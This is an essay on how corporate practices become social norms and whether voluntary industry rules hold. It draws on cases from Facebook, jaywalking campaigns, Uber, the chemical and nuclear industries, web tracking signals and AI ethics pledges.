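Facebook introduced News Feed in September 2006. Until then, people had to visit a friend's profile to find out what had changed. News Feed put the changes from all their friends on one page, and many users felt that Facebook was helping people to stalk them. Some 700,000 of the site's roughly ten million members joined a protest group. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apologised within days and added privacy controls, but he kept News Feed. The protest died down, and other social networks built similar feeds.

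Facebook's Beacon, launched in November 2007, failed. When Facebook members bought something from a participating website, Beacon could announce it to their friends. Sean Lane bought a diamond ring as a surprise for his wife, and she found out from Facebook. The campaign group MoveOn organised a petition, Overstock and other companies pulled out, and within a month Mark Zuckerberg apologised and let people turn Beacon off. Lane and others sued, and Facebook shut Beacon down as part of a settlement in 2009.

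The first protest was much larger, so the number of objectors doesn't explain the difference. News Feed rearranged information that friends could already see, and people came to rely on it. Beacon showed information from a shop to an audience the buyer hadn't chosen, mainly to benefit advertisers. It also depended on retailers, who could leave far more easily than Facebook's members. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. Facebook's later tracking tools again collected data about purchases on other sites, but didn't announce the purchases to friends. This fits what Zuboff calls redirection well and suggests that Facebook gave up the part of Beacon that people could see.

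In December 2009 Facebook changed its default settings so that more of what people posted was public. It told users that the change gave them "even greater control", as ACLU of Northern California's *Is Privacy on Facebook So Last Decade?* noted. On 8 January 2010 Zuckerberg gave a different reason in an interview quoted in Dark Reading's *Facebook CEO less privacy is social norm*. He said that people had become comfortable sharing "more openly and with more people", and that Facebook's role was to keep up with changing social norms. But he also said, "We decided that these would be social norms now."

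These remarks are hard to reconcile, because nobody has to decide on a norm that already exists. If users had wanted to share more with strangers, Facebook could have left the defaults unchanged and let them open up their own profiles.

This claim can be checked against *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012), which followed the Facebook profiles of 5,076 people at Carnegie Mellon University from 2005 to 2011. It recorded what was visible to a member of the university's network who had no Facebook friends. For most of that time, users showed less and less to such strangers in every category of information the study examined. Between 2009 and 2010 the trend stopped or reversed for several categories, which the researchers attribute to changes Facebook made to its interface and default settings. In most categories, public sharing had not fallen back to its earlier level by May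 2011.

Zuckerberg was partly right, since people were sharing more with their friends. The panel also consists of early members at one university, who may have been unusually careful. But among these users, the trend was the opposite of the one he described until his company changed the settings. He was promoting a norm while claiming to describe one, which helps a promoter because anyone who objects then seems out of step with everybody else.

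The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg* (2010) that people's reactions to a breach reveal the norm, and that the uproar over Facebook's new privacy settings proved Zuckerberg wrong. Later events support her. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users about the changes, and Facebook settled by promising to get their consent before overriding their privacy settings. In 2014 it changed the default audience for new members' posts from the public to friends. Facebook had passed a billion users by then, so its growth did not show that users had accepted the norm Zuckerberg announced.

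### How the motor industry changed what a street was for

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of American city streets, describes how carmakers and motoring clubs changed the public's view of where cars belonged. In 1910 most people, including many motorists, agreed that streets were not for fast driving. If a driver went faster than a horse-drawn vehicle and hurt someone, the driver alone was to blame. Children played in the road, and most judges defended pedestrians' right to walk there.

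Motorists could force people out of the way, and parents taught their children to look both ways, but this didn't mean people accepted that cars belonged in the street. In 1923, after years of heavy motor traffic, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the city's population, signed petitions for a device that would shut off a car's engine at twenty-five miles per hour. The industry campaigned against the proposal and voters overwhelmingly rejected it, but the scare convinced carmakers and motoring clubs that they had to change what people thought streets were for.

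Rules alone had not worked. Cities painted crosswalks, but most pedestrians ignored them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols.

Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. In safety campaigns, which local motoring groups usually backed, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining the word, and in New York a clown let a slow Model T bump into him again and again. Carmakers also tried to influence newspaper coverage. Their trade association gave reporters blank forms for recording accidents, then sent back statistics and its own conclusions about who was at fault. George Graham, who ran the scheme, knew before the first forms came back that pedestrians would get the blame. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate was complaining that it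 had become the fashion to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents.

Los Angeles combined publicity with law. The local automobile club helped persuade the city to delay enforcing its new 1925 traffic code while the club explained it to the public. At first, police mostly blew whistles at jaywalkers to make a crowd stare at them, instead of fining them. Within a year, a reporter found pedestrians obeying the signals. By 1930 most Americans agreed that a pedestrian who obstructed cars was a jaywalker, although many still crossed wherever they thought it safe.

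Cars became common before people accepted them, which fits the practice view, but the industry still had to argue for the norm, shame people who broke it and get it into law. Campaigners for pedestrians also tried to shame drivers with the insult "jay driver", but it never caught on. Norton thinks this was partly because they had no backer as powerful as the car industry.

It is hard to say how much the campaign itself achieved. Bunk's *Peter Norton* notes that Kansas City began arresting jaywalkers in 1912, well before the big campaigns of the 1920s. The number of registered cars in the United States also nearly tripled during that decade, so many people who had once seen the question as pedestrians now saw it as drivers.

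### Growing too big to ban

Modern companies can win over customers much faster than carmakers could. Barry and Pollman use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for going into a business whose plan depends largely on changing the law. Their main example is the ride-hailing company Uber. It opened in cities where its legality was doubtful at best, sometimes charged less for a ride than it paid the driver, and so gained customers who would complain if officials shut it down.

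When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the motor vehicles department to leave its drivers alone. When Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, wanted to limit Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for a car and linked to a petition. City hall received over 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

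The tactic suits only some businesses. Barry and Pollman argue that a company must be able to add customers quickly and cheaply, reach them easily when it wants their help, and offer something that many people value. Having some well-off customers also helps, because American legislators respond more to well-off people.

The victories didn't always last. Uber had become too popular for New York to ban, but the city still limited new ride-hailing licences in 2018, after streets had become more crowded and drivers' earnings had fallen. In France, Uber withdrew its UberPop service in 2015, after the country passed a law against it and police arrested two executives.

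Still, Uber has a better claim to public approval than Google had for collecting Wi-Fi data, because Uber's customers knew what they were getting and defended it. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) finds overlooked opportunities for "democratic feedback" in this kind of lawbreaking, and officials can learn something when a company breaks a rule and the public sides with the company. But the people who email city hall are mostly customers. Taxi drivers who had paid for expensive licences were also affected, and they had no app through which to organise a petition. Barry and Pollman add that popular support is a poor guide when the harms fall on outsiders, or when customers don't understand what they are giving up. People who hand over personal data often lack that understanding.

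### Resignation

The main objection to the practice view is that people may put up with something indefinitely without ever thinking it proper. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They call this condition "digital resignation", consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In a survey of about 1,500 American adults published in 2015, Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper found that 58 per cent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little.

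If so, online tracking is a stable practice that has not become a norm. One clue, as with land mines, is who has to make excuses. By the 1930s, a pedestrian who held up traffic was expected to have a reason. Companies, however, still assure the people they track that their privacy matters, and people who refuse to be tracked are not expected to explain why.

A defender of the practice view has two good replies. First, a company may not need a norm. Barry and Pollman observe that regulatory entrepreneurs don't necessarily care whether a legislature repeals a law or officials stop enforcing it. Similarly, an advertiser can use data from resigned people as easily as data from willing ones. Second, resignation may turn into acceptance. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper said that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting together, so they may come to accept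 practices they dislike. Their children may never know anything else. In the 1920s, American schools put pupils on trial for jaywalking before juries of their classmates, and those children grew up with the new rule against it.

But a practice that people merely put up with is vulnerable if someone gives them an easy way to refuse it. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By most industry estimates, a majority refused. Apple chose the wording of the question and has its own advertising business, so this was not a neutral test of opinion. Still, many people who had lived with such tracking for years rejected it once they could do so with one tap. Facebook's parent company, Meta, expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Facebook had bought full-page newspaper advertisements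 against Apple's plan, but its users did not come to its defence as Uber's had in Virginia.

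## Voluntary rules hold only when someone outside can punish a breach

App makers obeyed Apple's rule on tracking because Apple could remove their apps from its store if they didn't. According to the enforcement view, most rules of restraint work this way. Companies may sincerely believe a rule is right, but if following it costs them money, they will gradually stop unless an outsider can punish them.

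Voluntary rules can fail even when managers are honest. Suppose ten firms share an industry with a poor reputation. Each can spend 13 on a safeguard that improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 3 to every firm, or 30 in total. If all ten pay, each gains 30 and spends 13, which leaves it 17 better off. But a firm that skips the safeguard while the other nine pay gains 27 and spends nothing. Economists call such a firm a free rider. If all ten firms follow the same reasoning, none buys the safeguard and none gains anything.

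Each firm spends 13 to keep the pledge and gets 3 back, so keeping it has a net cost of 10. Suppose a firm loses 50 if an outsider catches it breaking the pledge. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, a breach costs 5 on average, so the firm breaks the pledge. With a 30 per cent chance, a breach costs 15, so the firm keeps it. The firm is indifferent at 20 per cent. A penalty of 150 would also be enough at a 10 per cent chance of detection, but no penalty is enough if there is no chance of detection.

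### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry is an unusually good test of voluntary rules, because many firms never joined its voluntary scheme and the law makes most sizeable plants report their toxic emissions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

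The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. From the end of the 1980s every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. A firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

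King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known than the rest, and to pollute more for their size and branch of the industry. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the scheme didn't seem to speed up its members' progress. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, so they put more weight on the absence of a benefit than on any harm. They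 also acknowledged that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

Another difficulty is that firms choose whether to join. If the firms that join find pollution hardest to cut, simply comparing members with non-members makes the scheme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join the scheme, but it wouldn't directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes.

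Membership of Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent non-member plant, which would cancel about four years of the industry's average progress. The estimate assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the firm's others. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and mostly found no difference, though some calculations of air pollution relative to plant size showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent. We can be fairly confident that the scheme didn't reduce pollution in these years, but much less confident that it raised pollution by about 16 per cent.

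King and Lenox suggest that a scheme could make its members worse by protecting them from criticism. A member accused of carelessness can reply that it follows the industry's code. Outsiders then find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones, and the bad ones face less pressure.

Evidence on accidents challenges the view that voluntary rules need outside enforcement. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that over the same years membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. No outside body certified members at the time, so the voluntary code seems to have reduced accidents without an outside check.

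The likely reason is that an explosion wrecks a firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from a toxic release falls on the neighbours. In the calculation above, keeping the safety code would therefore cost a firm much less than 10 on balance, and might even save it money. Government inspectors could also fine firms for unsafe workplaces, so the accident codes were never purely voluntary in effect.

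### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care's critics had long complained that nobody could check it. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group contacted 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the scheme required them to make public. About 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered all nine. The group tried again in 1998, after the association introduced reviews by other members, and found only a quarter of plants willing and able to share the information.

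Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry replied to King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. By then the association had decided to bring in outside auditors. From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an independent firm and renew it every three years.

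Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

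These results need not count against the enforcement view, because the auditors were certifying management practices. A plant could have excellent paperwork and high emissions, and the certificate carried no penalty for the emissions. Certification made a missing procedure more likely to be detected, but the neighbours weren't worried about procedures. The scheme may also have had less to add, because by 2002 the law already required much of what it did.

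### Nuclear operators and the fear of one accident

Self-regulation among American nuclear operators has a better reputation. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged the institute a surprising success. The operators were hostages of each other because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them.

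The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how closely INPO checks nuclear plants. Every two years, a team of about twenty spends two weeks at each site. Many of its members work for other operators, but none work for the company under inspection. INPO then grades the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president privately tells the assembled chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain why on the spot. A plant that receives a 5 must shut down, but no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s.

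Poor grades also cost money. The industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, may look at the grades and charges lower premiums for the best sites. No operator had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would risk losing its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, stands behind INPO. Rees, whom King and Lenox quote, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. They kept pressing the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but its response did not satisfy them. Their concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant shut. A panel convened by INPO then condemned Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan, and several of the company's top executives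 lost their jobs in 1988. Other operators took INPO more seriously after that.

Nobody can say how much of the industry's improvement is due to INPO, because every American operator belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. INPO also had conditions that other industries lack. There were few operators, and they competed less with one another than chemical firms do because governments regulated their business closely. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether an inspector that the industry pays can be impartial. The public can't judge for itself, since INPO shows the grades only to people inside the industry and its insurer.

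It is not yet clear whether the shared fear is enough to make new companies follow INPO's rules. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, warns newcomers that a significant accident at any plant would create problems for the entire industry. But an adviser to one startup, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

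The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans to inspect nuclear plants less often, partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture is strong. That reasoning is risky if the culture is strong partly because the NRC monitors the plants.

### Do Not Track and its successor

Online tracking allows a closer comparison because users have sent websites two very similar requests, the first without a law behind it and the second with one.

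The first was Do Not Track. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) sets out the final technical specification. When a user turns on the setting, the browser's requests for web pages include a short signal that the user doesn't want to be tracked. The signal doesn't block tracking. Each website and advertiser decides whether to respect it, and users can't easily tell which ones do.

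In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, formed a group to agree on the signal and on what a company receiving it should do. The browser makers, advertising companies and privacy campaigners in the group argued for years over what counted as tracking. The advertisers seemed willing to cooperate at first. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the main American advertising associations, promised at the White House that its members would honour a browser signal.

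Then Microsoft turned Do Not Track on in the express setup of Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that the signal now expressed Microsoft's preference instead of the user's. Roy Fielding, one of the specification's editors, agreed. According to PPC Land, in September 2012 he changed the Apache web server, which ran a large share of the world's websites, to ignore the signal from that browser. Apache's developers disabled the change a month later. That October the Alliance said its members needn't honour a signal that a browser maker had set, and in September 2013 it left the W3C talks.

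The advertisers' objection was reasonable, since a default is weak evidence of what people want. But the default also made the promise far more expensive to keep, because everyone with a popular browser might send the signal, rather than a few careful users. Nobody could penalise the advertisers for refusing to honour it. They could also claim to respect users' choices while denying that this signal was one. Endless disputes of this kind over how a norm applies can leave it with little effect.

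Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in April 2015, which removed the advertisers' stated objection. Most advertisers still ignored the signal, so the default can't have been the main obstacle by then. The W3C group closed in January 2019 because, according to its closing notice as quoted by LWN, too few companies had deployed the signal and there was no sign that more planned to. Apple removed the setting from Safari that March because an unusual setting could help trackers recognise a user. Mozilla, one of the first to offer the setting, later removed it from Firefox.

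Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser sends a signal that the user doesn't want a website to sell or share their personal information. But California's privacy law gives residents a right to refuse such sales, and its regulations require businesses covered by the law to treat the signal as a refusal. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. In 2025 California passed a law requiring browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

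A breach of Global Privacy Control is also fairly easy to detect, because an investigator can visit a website with the signal on and watch where the data goes. A website that ignores the signal in California risks a fine, whereas ignoring Do Not Track carried almost no risk. The comparison isn't perfect, because Global Privacy Control targets the sale and sharing of data, while Do Not Track was meant to cover tracking more generally. The law also settled what the newer signal means, which the W3C group failed to do for Do Not Track after years of work.

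### When customers and employees do the punishing

Defenders of self-regulation reply that governments aren't the only ones who can punish a company. Andrew King himself says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that pressure from campaign groups, like the threat of regulation, can discipline members of a scheme.

Customers have sometimes punished a breach. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. The British government had approved the plan, so Shell was breaking no law. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy in front of television cameras, German drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and Shell gave up the plan within weeks. Greenpeace later apologised for overstating how much oil was on board. Customers can punish a company quickly, but they may act on bad information.

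Business customers can be more persistent. Around 2000, Ford and General Motors began requiring their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001, an environmental management certificate that depends on outside audits. A supplier without it could lose a contract. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants with this certificate, unlike the certified members of Responsible Care, cut their pollution more than other plants did. The carmakers' demands may be part of the reason, though the studies don't establish that.

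Employees have power when they are hard to replace. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

Given these cases, it is hard to defend a narrow version of the enforcement view, in which only the state can punish. But a version that counts any loss to a company as punishment is too broad, because some loss can be found behind almost any rule that holds. It is more useful to ask whether somebody can see the breach and has enough power over the company to make it matter. German drivers could buy petrol across the road and retailers could leave Facebook's Beacon, but people living near a chemical plant usually have no such option.

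Outsiders may not know when a company has broken a voluntary rule. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because federal law made plants report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Groups that score AI companies on their commitments face the same problem when only the company has the evidence, which is one reason some AI statutes now require disclosure.

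## Voluntary rules are a way to hold off the law

On the delay view, a voluntary rule succeeds if it holds off legislation, whether or not anyone comes to think the promised conduct is right. A company may address its pledge to the public, but it is trying to influence legislators. American film ratings have succeeded by this standard, since the studios have rated their own films since 1968 and no federal law restricts which films children may see.

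It is hard to prove that a pledge has delayed a law. American courts would probably have struck down a law on film ratings as a breach of free speech, so the studios' voluntary ratings may not have held off any law. Failures are easier to recognise. Malhotra (2019) gives the example of Juul, an e-cigarette maker that limited shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours to avoid a wider ban. In January 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration still told manufacturers to stop selling fruit and mint cartridges.

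### What it costs to prevent a campaign

An established company can sometimes discourage a competitor from entering its market by making it unprofitable to do so. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) applies this idea to politics. An industry can discourage people from campaigning for a law by giving them part of what they would have won.

Suppose citizens value a strict law at 50, and campaigning for it would cost them 30 in money and effort. If the industry does nothing, they campaign and end up 20 better off. If the industry first adopts voluntary measures that citizens value at 21, the law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign would cost, so they don't campaign. Any measures they value at more than 20 would have the same effect. If the law would have cost the industry 60 and the voluntary measures cost it 15, the industry saves 45. Citizens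 end up 1 better off than if they had campaigned and won.

How much the industry must offer depends on how easily its critics can organise. Suppose a law is worth 50 to them. If campaigning for it costs 10, the industry must offer measures worth more than 40 to prevent a campaign. If campaigning costs 60, nobody will do it, and the industry doesn't have to offer anything. The model therefore predicts that companies will do most where their critics are well organised, even if no law passes. Maxwell and colleagues found this pattern in releases of toxic chemicals, which fell as membership of conservation groups rose. But customers may also be more demanding where such groups are growing, so the threat of a law may not fully explain the fall.

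The public is no worse off under this bargain if people judge the measures correctly. If they think the measures are worth 21 when they are worth 5, they give up a campaign that would have left them with 20, and so lose 15. They can also lose if the industry drops the measures once its critics have disbanded, or if it makes campaigning harder. If a campaign costs 45 instead of 30, the industry has to offer only just over 5 instead of just over 20. The industry has to satisfy only the people who would otherwise campaign, so if most of the harm falls on people in other countries, the measures may do nothing for them.

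Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three creators, is more hopeful. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), he points out that citizens who accept voluntary measures keep the resources they would have spent on a campaign and can use them later to demand more.

### Do pledges reduce support for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again. Depending on the version, all or half of the companies in the industry promised to use either 30 or 70 per cent recycled plastic.

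Even fairly modest promises made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than what they promised. In simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4 per cent when it made a demanding one. An industry could therefore make a promise that changed little and still get most of the political benefit of a demanding one.

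Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much smaller effects in two experiments with over 2,800 Americans. Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts to protect bees from certain insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with an industry-wide pledge, they found no effect in the full sample.

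We should therefore doubt that pledges change public opinion much. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. But the delay view could still be right even if voters are discontented, because many people may want a law and still find it too expensive to campaign for one. Kim and colleagues also note that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help companies that lobby regulators directly.

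Governments sometimes make delaying a law more attractive to companies. In 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration proposed a tax on energy, dropped it within months because of political resistance, and turned to voluntary programmes that offered companies free technical help. Lyon argues that an industry has more reason to fight a law if it expects to be offered such help when the law is defeated.

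However, a pledge by a single company can bring a law closer. In 1988 DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, promised to stop making them by 1999. Two years later governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, replacing its requirement to halve CFC production with a complete phase-out. DuPont's promise had suggested that a phase-out was affordable, and DuPont benefited most because it was ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes. The view that voluntary rules delay the law therefore fits pledges by a whole industry better than pledges by a company that hopes to see its rivals regulated. Private rules can also complement public ones. *Blurred Lines* (Green, 2020) found that those on carbon emissions largely do, although most of the links between the two are weak.

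### Why companies adopt rules they don't follow

A pledge that delays a law burdens a company least if it changes nothing in practice. Meyer and Rowan's *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977) explains how this can happen without anyone planning to deceive. An organisation needs outsiders' confidence, and gains it by having the departments, policies and experts they expect. These often interfere with its daily work, but rejecting them would lose it support, and admitting that they are for show would discredit them. So the organisation usually keeps them but limits their effect on the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

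Managers decouple a policy from practice by stating its goals vaguely and not inspecting the results closely. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals promised to treat patients and tried to ignore information on how many they cured. Decoupling is harder when outsiders can judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but outsiders have much more trouble telling whether a school has educated its pupils or a company has developed its AI responsibly.

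A company can also follow its own policy and still not achieve the policy's purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls this a gap between means and ends, and argues that it is now more common than a gap between policy and practice. The chemical plants that were certified under Responsible Care but polluted no less than other plants seem to be an example.

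A gap of either kind is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. It found that when local managers responded to outside pressure without central coordination, decoupling (a gap between policy and practice) was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

### The AI ethics principles of 2016 to 2019

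In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016), written on behalf of Google's subsidiary DeepMind, described it as a non-profit forum that would develop best practices on difficult ethical questions. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, the founders said it would not lobby governments, at least for the moment.

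Many other organisations soon published their own principles. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 sets of guidelines, 88 per cent of them published after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 sets, fairness or justice in 68 and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all of them.

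The documents differed on what the principles meant and how to put them into practice, so the norm may not have spread as quickly as it seems. On transparency, data protection authorities and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. A company can adopt a technical solution without letting anyone check its work, so this difference is what we would expect if companies use voluntary rules to delay legislation.

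Critics called such efforts "ethics washing". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines this as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. One critic, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. In 2019 he wrote that he had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Industry representatives objected, and the published guidelines listed only "critical concerns".

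If companies hoped that principles would prevent legislation, they failed in Europe. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The Act bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but does not apply to military systems. The US Congress passed no general AI law in those years, but it has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so we can't tell whether the principles made any difference there.

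Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies misuse ethics ("ethics washing") but warns against "ethics bashing", which is dismissing moral philosophy because of that misuse. Moral philosophy does not require self-regulation. It can help people compare self-regulation with a law, and the comparison may well favour the law. The charge of ethics washing is itself a moral criticism, so critics who dismiss ethics undermine their own case.

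### Staff who had to put the principles into practice

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues studied what happened to AI ethics inside technology companies. They contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Many of the other people they contacted declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and gave the researchers an idea of how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

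The ethics staff's colleagues were mostly friendly, but product launches took priority. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay its release. The ethics staff usually had no authority to require changes. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

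Performance metrics were another barrier. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, and it was hard to show that an ethical safeguard had improved any of them. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw anyone do it. Engineers who tried tools for measuring fairness asked what score they needed, and often nobody could tell them.

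Frequent reorganisations made both problems worse. Ethics staff lacked authority, so they relied on personal relationships, and each reorganisation broke up some of these. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had.

Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these problems are, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. But the interviews do make it more plausible that decoupling can happen without anyone planning it. Executives who reward fast launches and growth will get them, whatever principles they have published. The staff responsible for self-regulation also tended to want a law. They agreed that regulation, especially with fines, would make executives take their work more seriously,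 though some feared that the rules would suit some products badly.

Companies' public claims also differ from their practices for reasons unrelated to legislation. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at AI start-ups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Many of them considered "AI" a vague marketing term but used it anyway to impress investors and clients.

### Google's promise not to build AI for weapons

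Google's pledge not to build AI weapons owed more to its employees than to legislators. In June 2018, after the protests against Project Maven, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They ruled out several applications, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity. Congress was not close to banning AI weapons, so Google had little legislation to delay, but it did risk employees resigning.

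The pledge may have affected at least one decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

Later disputes were about what the pledge covered. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Some employees objected that the Israeli military could use the services, and Google replied that the contract was not aimed at work relevant to weapons. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests in its offices.

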